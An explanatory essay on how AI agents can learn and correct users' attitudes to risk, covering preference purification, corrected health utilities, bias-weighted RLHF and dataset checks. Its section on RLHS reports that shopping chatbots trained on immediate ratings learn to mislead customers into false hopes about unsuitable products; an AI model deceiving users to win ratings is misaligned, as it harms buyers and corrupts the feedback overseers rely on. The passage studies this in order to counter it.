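Clatterbuck and colleagues sum up the case for stated preferences as "do as I say, not as I do". People may want an AI to make better choices than they do. If the traveller asks her agent to stop her from booking tight connections, her past bookings show the habit she wants to break, and the agent would be wrong to treat them as evidence against her request.

An instruction also has an authority that a survey answer lacks. When she tells an agent what to do with her savings, the decision is hers to make, and an agent that overrules her because her past trades suggest something else takes it away from her. When she answers a question about an imaginary job, she isn't telling anyone to do anything. Respect for her autonomy is therefore a reason to follow her instructions, but not to follow an r that a developer has calculated from her answers to vignettes. That number is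 only evidence of what she wants, and poor evidence if she made up her answers on the spot. People can make up instructions on the spot too, particularly when an app asks for them during setup.

How closely an agent should follow a person's attitude to risk also depends on why she has it. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings. The bet pays off, and she ends up with slightly more than safe investments would have earned. If she is cautious only because she wants enough money to retire on, she has lost nothing she values, although the adviser exposed her to serious danger. But if she also dislikes having her savings gambled with, or thinks of herself as a prudent person, the adviser has taken something from her even though she is richer.

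An agent could reasonably use a bolder strategy for the first kind of client if that served her goals better, but it should follow the second kind of client's own strategy. We can't distinguish the two with a price list, because both might switch to the riskier option in the same row.

### What she would want on reflection

If a person's words and choices both contain mistakes, an AI could try to remove them and follow what is left. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification and trace it through much of the economics of well-being since the early 2000s. In Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's influential version, the goal is to find out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

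In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker showed how to apply the idea through a calculation. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical health risks. Because the patient's answers contradict expected utility theory, the doctor fits prospect theory to them, removes the probability weighting and the extra weight on losses, and uses the remaining utilities to choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

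The same calculation applies to the gambles in the Haifa experiment. Suppose a woman reads about an 80 percent chance of winning 4 points and chooses a certain 3 points instead. If her utility is linear and her γ is 0.78, she values the gamble at 2.9 points. Purification replaces her decision weight of 0.72 with the true probability of 0.80, which raises the value to 3.2, so an agent would take the gamble she refused. Now suppose another woman makes the same choice but weights probabilities accurately and has an r of 0.3. Her caution comes from her utility curve, which purification doesn't change, so the agent would take the certain 3 points for her. The agent would choose differently for two women who gave the same answer, because purification treats distorted probability weights as a mistake and the utility curve as a preference.

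Infante and colleagues object that nobody has shown that the first woman made a mistake. She knew the probability was 80 percent and would have said so if asked. She would have made an error if she had tried to calculate an expected utility and accidentally used 0.72, but hardly anyone chooses that way. Her choice differs from what expected utility theory recommends, but the theory alone can't show that she reasoned incorrectly.

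They also question a more general assumption behind purification, that inside each person is a rational agent with consistent preferences, whom ordinary psychology prevents from acting on them. To test this, they imagine Joe, who chooses cake in a cafeteria if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They then give him perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control, but leave his feelings unchanged. He now knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much healthier the fruit is. Unless there is a formula for how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth, his reasoning may not favour either. He could then take whichever is at the front without making a mistake, so removing all his errors might not reveal a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

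The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a cautious form of purification, replied that we can sometimes identify what matters most to a person without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he would presumably be better off with the fruit. Infante and colleagues (2016) answer in ‘On the Econ within’ that Joe's regret also depends on the context. He regrets the cake when he is in front of a mirror, but he might have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria. Asking Joe which mood reflects his real self doesn't help, because his answer could also depend on his mood.

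This is a good reply if Joe's regrets are that balanced. If he regrets the cake nearly every time and almost never regrets the fruit, an agent has some evidence about what he wants overall, even if no perfectly consistent version of him exists. A traveller who regrets booking one tight connection just after missing it gives her agent much weaker evidence.

Reflection can also make a person's choices consistent without uncovering a preference they already had. When the statistician Leonard Savage first saw Allais's two questions about lotteries, he gave the pair of answers that violates expected utility theory, which he had helped to develop. He then rewrote the lotteries as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In each question, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever lottery he picked, so he decided to consider only the other 11. On those tickets, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a 10 in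 11 chance of $2,500,000, so he reversed his answer to the second question and said he had corrected an error.

Savage could just as well have kept his second answer and changed his first, which would have made him consistent but more willing to take risks. Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that a person's attitudes often don't determine which answer she should change. Thoma accepts that people ought to obey expected utility theory, but denies that this lets us measure precisely what they want. The theory requires an inconsistent person to adopt consistent preferences but doesn't specify which ones, and until she has adopted them, there may be no fact about how much risk she wants to take.

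Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by basing it on structural rationality, the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the need for an inner agent, but Savage could have made his attitudes fit together in either direction. According to Thoma, Beck responds by appealing to further reasons for choosing one direction. An AI agent can do that too, for example by leaning towards whatever is better for its user's health. On Thoma's view, the AI is then no longer following only the user's preferences, and its developer should admit this. The doctor's calculation has the same problem, because removing the patient's probability weighting makes her neutral towards risk in a way that her answers were not.

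These objections don't apply to every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than necessary for exactly the same electricity. An agent can also safely correct a user's false beliefs about the odds. Thoma also recommends a framework by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that sets aside choices based on clear mistakes and draws a conclusion only where the remaining choices agree across contexts. An agent using it would often have to admit that it doesn't know what its user prefers.

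A developer's software may still need one number for each user. Infante and colleagues don't object to tidying up inconsistent data for a model, as long as nobody claims the result is the preference the person had all along. An r obtained this way can help an agent choose when its user hasn't said what she wants, but it is a weak reason to overrule a choice she has stated.

### One gamble or a hundred

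Sometimes a vignette and a later choice disagree because they were about different decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse it, but many of them would be more willing to accept a hundred such flips. The average gain per flip is

0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $750 = $125

Each flip gains $125 on average (Clatterbuck and colleagues mistakenly put it at $250), so a hundred flips gain $12,500 on average. A single flip loses money half the time, whereas a hundred flips lose money only if 42 or fewer come up heads, which has a probability of about 7 percent.

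Whether someone who refuses one flip should also refuse a hundred depends on why she refuses. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that accepting the series can be a mistake. Suppose she would refuse a single flip no matter how much she had already won or lost. After 99 flips she would want to stop, so 99 flips are better for her than 100. By the same reasoning 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. The exponential formula that Dhoot and colleagues used to train cautious AIs behaves like this. Under it, one flip is worth about −$681 and a hundred are worth exactly a hundred times as much, or about −$68,000. (They meant the formula for an AI's own money, but any exponential curve that refuses one flip also refuses a hundred.)

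Buchak's theory can give the opposite result. If a woman squares the probability of doing better, as in the earlier example, one flip is worth −750 + 0.25 × 1,750, or about −$313, and she refuses it. But if she keeps the same attitude to risk and applies the rule to the total from a hundred flips, the series is worth about $7,600 to her, because a bad total is so unlikely.

| | One flip | A hundred flips |
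|---|---|---|
| Average gain | $125 | $12,500 |
| Chance of losing money | 50% | 7% |
| Value under the exponential formula | −$681 | −$68,000 |
| Value if she squares the probabilities | −$313 | $7,600 |

Both formulas fit her refusal of the single flip, so an agent can't use that answer to decide what to do about the series. Agents make many small decisions, and one that relied only on this refusal might turn down a hundred good opportunities that she would gladly have accepted as a group.

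The averaging works only if the outcomes are independent and she can afford the losses along the way. If a single coin flip decided all hundred bets, she would have an even chance of losing $75,000. A hundred flights on the same snowy day are more like that single flip than like a hundred separate ones. Repetition can also make a risk worse. Someone might accept a single 1 percent chance of losing all her savings for a large enough reward, but an agent that took the same chance every month would have about a 63 percent chance of ruining her within 100 months.

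### When the agent doesn't know

An agent often has to act before it has learned much about its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe Buchak's principle for such cases, which is to use the person's own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise to choose as if she had the most cautious reasonable one. In Buchak's example, a woman who drives a carpool discovers that the rear seat belts are broken. She would need every passenger's permission to drive without repairing the belts, but she wouldn't need permission to repair them and arrive late, even if it turned out that the passengers would all rather have taken the risk.

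Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can also harm people by depriving them of gains. They reproduce an illustration from the broker Charles Schwab in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grows to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one. The conservative portfolio's largest loss along the way was 14 percent, and the aggressive portfolio's was 44 percent. A client who would happily have accepted the larger swings could fairly complain if her adviser had assumed she was timid and chosen the conservative portfolio. Treating the half million dollars she missed as less important than a loss of the same size is already a cautious view, so the principle assumes some of the risk aversion it recommends.

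The principle is most convincing when the possible harm is serious and permanent and caution requires little sacrifice, as with the seat belts. It is less convincing for long-term savings. It also doesn't always identify the cautious option. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit because its passenger is very averse to being late. Speeding reduces her risk of being late but endangers everyone's lives.

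An agent also has to decide when it knows enough about a user to drop the default. Answers to risk tasks are so noisy that one bold answer shouldn't move the agent far from it. Bakshi and colleagues' formula for investment advice also gives a single answer limited weight, but it starts from what is typical of similar people. Buchak's principle starts from the cautious end of the reasonable range. For a new user who has answered one question, the starting point could matter more than her answer.

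### When other people share the risk

So far the user has borne most of the risk herself. In 2016 the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues published surveys about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Respondents generally approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but were less willing to buy one themselves and preferred a car that would protect its passengers.

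Both survey answers were hypothetical, since nobody bought a car, so the conflict is not between stated and revealed preferences. The two answers may still be consistent, because people judged as members of the public which cars would be best for everyone, and as buyers which car would be best for them and their families. Even perfect sales data would show only what buyers want, and would leave out the pedestrians who bear part of the risk. Reflection might not remove the conflict, since a well-informed buyer could still want protection for her children and a rule that binds everyone else.

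*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI should follow the norms that suit its role instead of aiming to satisfy one person's preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should aim to be what a good assistant ought to be. On this view, people's judgments are still useful as data about the norms. The paper adds that RLHF already largely works this way, because annotators usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as harmlessness instead of reporting what they would want as users.

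Norms of this kind help most where a user's preference shouldn't decide the matter. A human driver may not speed because a passenger is in a hurry, and a doctor doesn't have to order every possible test because a patient is very anxious. A self-driving car could have similar limits, whatever its owner prefers. But if a developer learns those limits from annotators, a misleading question can distort their answers about what a good driver would do, just as it can distort their answers about what they want. For example, visitors to the Moral Machine seemed to endorse saving women over men until Bigman and Gray offered people a way to say that gender shouldn't count.

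Norms also leave many private choices open. Standards of good travel planning don't determine whether a particular traveller should take a long or a short layover. A good travel agent would book the one she wants, so an AI in the same role still has to find out which she prefers.

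## Can preferences about risk be collected or corrected in a better way?

Health economists had to deal with distorted answers about risk long before AI developers did. To compare treatments, they need to know how bad people think an illness is. In one common method, the standard gamble, people imagine risking their lives to be rid of it. Suppose a woman imagines having arthritis for life. She can keep it or take a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her within a week. The interviewer changes p until she finds the two options equally good. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, then under expected utility theory arthritis has a utility of p.

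The patient's answer also depends on how she weighs the odds and how much she fears losing what she has. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) present a calculation designed to remove both influences, for use by a doctor whose patient is unconscious.

### Correcting one answer

Suppose the woman settles on 85 percent. The correction assumes that she takes life with arthritis as her starting point. If arthritis has utility U, full health is a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. She finds the options equally good when the gain and the loss balance:

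w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are her probability weights for gains and losses, and λ measures loss aversion, which is how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p))

Tversky and Kahneman estimated a γ of 0.61 for gains, a γ of 0.69 for losses and a λ of 2.25 for a typical person. These values give the 85 percent chance of full health a weight of 0.65 and the 15 percent chance of death a weight of 0.22. Multiplying the weight on death by λ to account for loss aversion raises it to 0.49. The utility of arthritis is then 0.65/(0.65 + 0.49), or 0.57 instead of 0.85.

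This correction could change what an AI recommends. Suppose an operation has a 75 percent chance of restoring her health and a 25 percent chance of killing her. An agent that maximizes expected utility would advise against the operation if it used the uncorrected utility of 0.85, but would recommend it if it used the corrected utility of 0.57, even though she has said she wants at least an 85 percent chance of success.

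The result also depends on the assumed starting point. van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, compared three possibilities, which would turn her answer into three different utilities:

| Her starting point | Formula for U | Utility of arthritis |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | p | 0.85 |
| Full health, so arthritis and death are both losses | 1 − w⁻(1 − p) | 0.78 |
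| Death, so arthritis and full health are both gains | w⁺(p) | 0.65 |
| Arthritis, so she could gain or lose | as above | 0.57 |

To see which version worked best, van Osch and colleagues also used the time trade-off, which asks people how many years of life they would give up to be healthy for the rest and involves no probabilities. Among 43 healthy participants who considered six states of arthritis, its results agreed best with the version that starts from death. But the researchers consider arthritis the more plausible starting point, and they suspect that the time trade-off gives utilities that are too high because people hate to give up years of life, so the agreement doesn't show that either method is accurate.

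### Does the correction work?

In 2001 the correction removed the differences between the standard gamble and another method of measuring utility. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues got a less clear result in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (2005), where they measured the utilities of 65 students in Murcia with five methods that should all agree. Under expected utility theory with utility proportional to years of life, six to nine of the ten pairs of methods differed significantly, depending on the illness and how long it lasted. With Tversky and Kahneman's values, four to seven pairs still did. When Bleichrodt and colleagues chose values that made the five methods agree as closely as possible, one to four pairs differed, but that improvement is partly due to choosing the values for that purpose.

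A typical person's values may also be wrong for a particular patient. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) asked 97 students in Rotterdam enough questions to measure each student's probability weights and loss aversion separately. For the mildest illness, the correction lowered the average utility from 0.75 to 0.51 with the standard gamble and from 0.67 to 0.49 with the time trade-off, and the remaining difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. When the researchers instead used standard curves for the weights and for the value of years of life, a gap of about 0.1 remained.

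The students differed widely in loss aversion, with λ ranging from 1.00 to 3.52 for the middle half of them. With the probability weights from the worked example, an answer of 85 percent would become a utility of 0.75 at the lower value and 0.46 at the higher. A developer who used 2.25 for everyone would therefore overcorrect some users and undercorrect others. Measuring each user is not easy either. The sessions took about 55 minutes, and 29 of the 97 students still valued an illness below another that was at least as bad in every respect.

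Agreement between two corrected methods is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that the person wants an agent to use the corrected utility. To conclude that, the developer has to assume that probability weighting and loss aversion are errors, which Infante and colleagues dispute. Lipman and colleagues decline to call loss aversion irrational and present the correction as a way to make different methods agree.

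In 2001, Bleichrodt and colleagues recommended corrected utilities for cases where the biases can't be corrected in an interactive session. An AI assistant can usually hold such a session. It can tell the woman that her answer means refusing an operation with an 80 percent chance of success, and ask whether she would really refuse it. The formula is more useful for old survey data or for a patient who can no longer answer.

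None of this deals with the fact that respondents don't face the gamble for real. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026), in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, tried to encourage careful answers with a Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Such a reward can encourage honesty, but it can't help people who don't know what they would choose if the gamble were real.

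### Giving suspicious answers less weight

A developer can also leave the answers as they are and let the suspicious ones count for less in training. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this by multiplying the difference between the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number β. When β is near 0, the formula treats the choice as close to a coin toss, so the choice hardly affects the scores. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. In the new method, a language model first estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The training procedure then sets

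β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how abruptly it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. If 75 annotators fall for a bias and 25 don't, and the language model spots every case, the 25 have about 18 times as much influence at the start of training as the 75.

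The estimate applies to the option the annotator chose, not to the whole question. In a puzzle by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An annotator who avoids this mistake keeps her full influence, but she would lose some of it if the method discounted the whole question.

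The researchers tested the method on about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. They simulated the annotators' choices, usually with three biased choices for every unbiased one, and trained the small model Mistral-7B on them. Before training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time. The table shows the results after training.

| Biased choices for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers, fixed β | Unbiased answers, varying β |
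|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the model adopted the majority's bias almost completely. Changing the fixed value didn't help, because doing so rescales every score difference without changing which answer scores higher. With the varying β, the model learned from the minority even when the majority outnumbered it five to one. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8 to 60.0 percent.

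These results depend on how accurately the language model identifies each bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it identified with less than 55 percent accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also needed 20 examples with known answers for each bias, because the language model consistently got some biases backwards and they had to reverse its answers.

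That is a serious obstacle for questions about risk. Unlike the Linda puzzle, a choice between a certain $3 and an 80 percent chance of $4 has no right answer. A language model trained on text about prospect theory might label choosing the certain $3 as a bias, and training would then give cautious users less influence. The paper acknowledges the danger of paternalism and defends the method as applying only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. But those experiments can show that two answers contradict each other, as in the disease problem, without showing which is wrong. The method also needs some annotators to choose well. If a question misleads everyone, giving all the answers less weight leaves no better ones to learn from.

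### Rating advice after seeing what happened

Some answers mislead because people give them too early. A customer who has just talked to a shopping chatbot knows whether the conversation was pleasant, but not yet whether the television it recommended will do what she needs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that RLHF therefore rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge the advice.

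Let U be the total value to the user of everything that happens after the conversation, with later events counting for less.

- The foresight value is the expected value of U given what the user believes after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the expected value of U given what the AI's world model predicts. A world model is a model that simulates what happens next.

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the user's beliefs, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value if the world model is never given the conversation.

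Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. In the experiments, buying nothing is worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product is worth −1. A suitable product is worth up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable one. A dishonest chatbot convinces her that one television has a 95 percent chance of being suitable and the best value. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1, or 0.90, but the hindsight value is −1. An honest chatbot tells her that no television is suitable, so she buys nothing and both values are 0. The dishonest chatbot therefore gets a higher rating than the honest one if she rates them immediately, but a lower one if she rates them after the outcome.

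Liang and colleagues trained two small models as shopping assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose a product or none, simulated the outcome, and then judged which of two conversations had been better. Training used 10,000 such comparisons. When one of the assistants, Llama-2-7B, was trained on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value of their decisions fell to −0.71. When it was trained on feedback given after the outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true value was 0.18. The same pattern appeared when the models recommended restaurants and online courses.

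The researchers then had 200 people shop with versions of the other assistant, Llama-3-8B. Each person had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution. They rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
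| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first rating would have found almost no difference between the two assistants. This is good evidence that it matters when a question is asked, although the participants were shopping to meet requirements the researchers had assigned them.

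The method depends on the simulator being accurate about the outcomes that matter. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no incentive to distort a simulator that isn't given the conversation. They also found that true value was still positive, at 0.12 instead of 0.18, when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes. But the simulator's errors still get into training. If it makes tight connections look safer than they are, evaluators will prefer advice to book them. Outcomes in the shopping task were easy to simulate because they depended on a listed feature of the product.

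Risk adds a problem that the shopping experiments didn't test. Suppose a short layover saves two hours 99 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the traveller stranded overnight. An evaluator who sees one simulated trip with each layover will prefer the short one in 99 comparisons out of 100, and a reward model fitted to those choices will score it about 4.6 higher. If the rare outcome were a fatal accident instead, the evaluator would still prefer the short layover 99 times out of 100, and the score would stay the same, because each comparison records which trip went better but not by how much.

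Ratings don't solve this if the scale is short. On a scale from 1 to 5, one disaster can lower the average of 100 ratings by at most 0.04. The developer could instead show evaluators 100 simulated trips for each option and ask them to judge the trips together. Evaluators would see the one disaster in proportion to the other trips, but a harm with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be missing from about 90 percent of such sets. The developer would have to add it and state how rare it is, so evaluators would again be judging something like a risk vignette.

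### One question and five profiles

Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend against relying on hypothetical lotteries at all. They argue that a model that fits the answers closely is likely to learn the quirks of the questions, and that a rougher measure can predict better than a precise one when the data are this noisy.

Their alternative begins with the German household survey's general question about willingness to take risks. The answer, from 0 to 10, assigns the user to one of five profiles, which they illustrate with international flights:

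| Answer | Profile | Time at the airport before departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The developer also labels the actions an agent could take, from extremely safe to extremely risky. Experts could supply the labels, or the developer could calculate them from data. For example, the agent might judge each action by the worst 5 percent of its possible outcomes for the most cautious profile. The agent then chooses actions that match the user's profile.

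After that, the agent learns from what she does and from simple questions, such as whether a layover was too long, too short or just right. What it learns about travel applies only to travel. If she keeps choosing tighter connections than her profile suggests, the agent books tighter connections but doesn't take more risks with her health. If her behaviour differs greatly from her answer, the agent can move her to another profile.

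Clatterbuck and colleagues proposed this design without testing it. Starting from self-descriptions has some support, because they are steadier over time than choices between lotteries. A profile is also easier for a user to check than a value of r, since she can tell immediately whether she wants to be at the airport four hours early.

But a coarse scale doesn't remove the noise. Someone who usually answers 5, but whose answers typically differ from that by 1.5 points, will fall outside the default profile about a third of the time. The agent might then send her to the airport an hour earlier or later because of the day she set it up. The design also assumes that people who give the same answer want the same behaviour. Two people who both answer 2 may disagree about whether that means four hours at the airport, especially if one lives near an airport with short queues. Since questions about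 a particular area best predict behaviour there, an agent that plans travel could ask about travel.

An agent that learns about each area separately also ignores useful information. If willingness to take risks correlates at about 0.5 between areas, as it did in the German survey, a person who is one standard deviation bolder than average with travel is probably about half a standard deviation bolder with health. The agent may see dozens of her flights and only one or two of her medical decisions, so her answer to the opening question would have the most influence on medical decisions, where the stakes are highest.

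### Checking a dataset of 10,000 comparisons

A developer can build checks into the data whichever method she uses. Suppose she collects 10,000 comparisons about risk and each takes an annotator one minute, for a total of about 167 hours. The sizes in this table are illustrative.

| Check | Extra cost | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 500 comparisons a week later | 500 answers, or about 8 hours | Answers that change from day to day | A bias that affects both answers |
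| Give a random half of the annotators another wording | No extra answers, but someone must write and check the wording | A shift caused by the wording | Which wording is better, or a flaw in both |
| Offer "no preference" in 1,000 comparisons | About 430 answers if 30 percent choose it | Preferences that appear only when people have to choose | Whether people are indifferent, undecided or tired |
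| Keep 400 real decisions out of training | Months of waiting, and users who agree to share their decisions | Whether the answers predict what people do | Whether people want an agent to do the same |

The developer can use the repeated comparisons to estimate the highest accuracy her reward model could reach. If people choose the same option 68 percent of the time when asked again, and their errors are independent, even a perfect model can match at most 80 percent of single answers. (Someone who gives her usual answer with probability 0.8 repeats herself with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68.) A model that matches 78 percent has little room to improve, and a match of 90 percent on new answers would be a reason to check the test for mistakes.

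Screening annotators in advance can't replace this check, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, political, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent they were.

A developer can test wording at little extra cost because every answer still counts as data. With 5,000 answers to each wording, she can measure an average shift towards the safer option to within about 2 percentage points. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, and if she divides the comparisons into 20 topics, she can measure the shift in each only to within about 9 points. Even small changes in wording are worth testing, because in a supplementary survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13 percent of annotators scored prompts inconsistently when only the surface wording differed. Randomly switching the order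 of the options adds no extra cost and can reveal people who pick whichever comes first.

A "no preference" button can have a large effect on survey answers, as Bigman and Gray's survey about self-driving cars showed. The developer should offer it in randomly chosen comparisons and compare the results with those from forced choices. The button also needs careful wording, because tired annotators may use it to finish sooner. Asking some of the people who choose it why they did so would help to separate those who find the options equally good from those who have no opinion.

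Checking the model against real decisions is the most expensive of the four checks and the only one that tests validity against behaviour. The developer should use decisions that people made after answering the questions, and compare the model with a simple guess that ignores the individual. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, that guess was right 65 percent of the time. With 400 decisions, the developer can measure accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a model that is right 75 percent of the time from the guess, but not to choose between two models that differ by 3 points. If one decision in 1,000 ends in a serious accident, there is a 67 percent chance that the 400 decisions include no serious accidents.

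Paid choices are a cheaper substitute. If 400 choices involve about $20 each and the developer pays out one in ten, the payments come to about $800. But the developer would learn only about people's preferences over small gambles for money.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking every answer would cost too much. They argue that a small set of repeated items provides useful information, but they don't say how little checking is enough. Running the wording and "no preference" checks early can also save money, because if the developer finds a large shift in the first 1,000 comparisons, she can rewrite the question before paying for the other 9,000.
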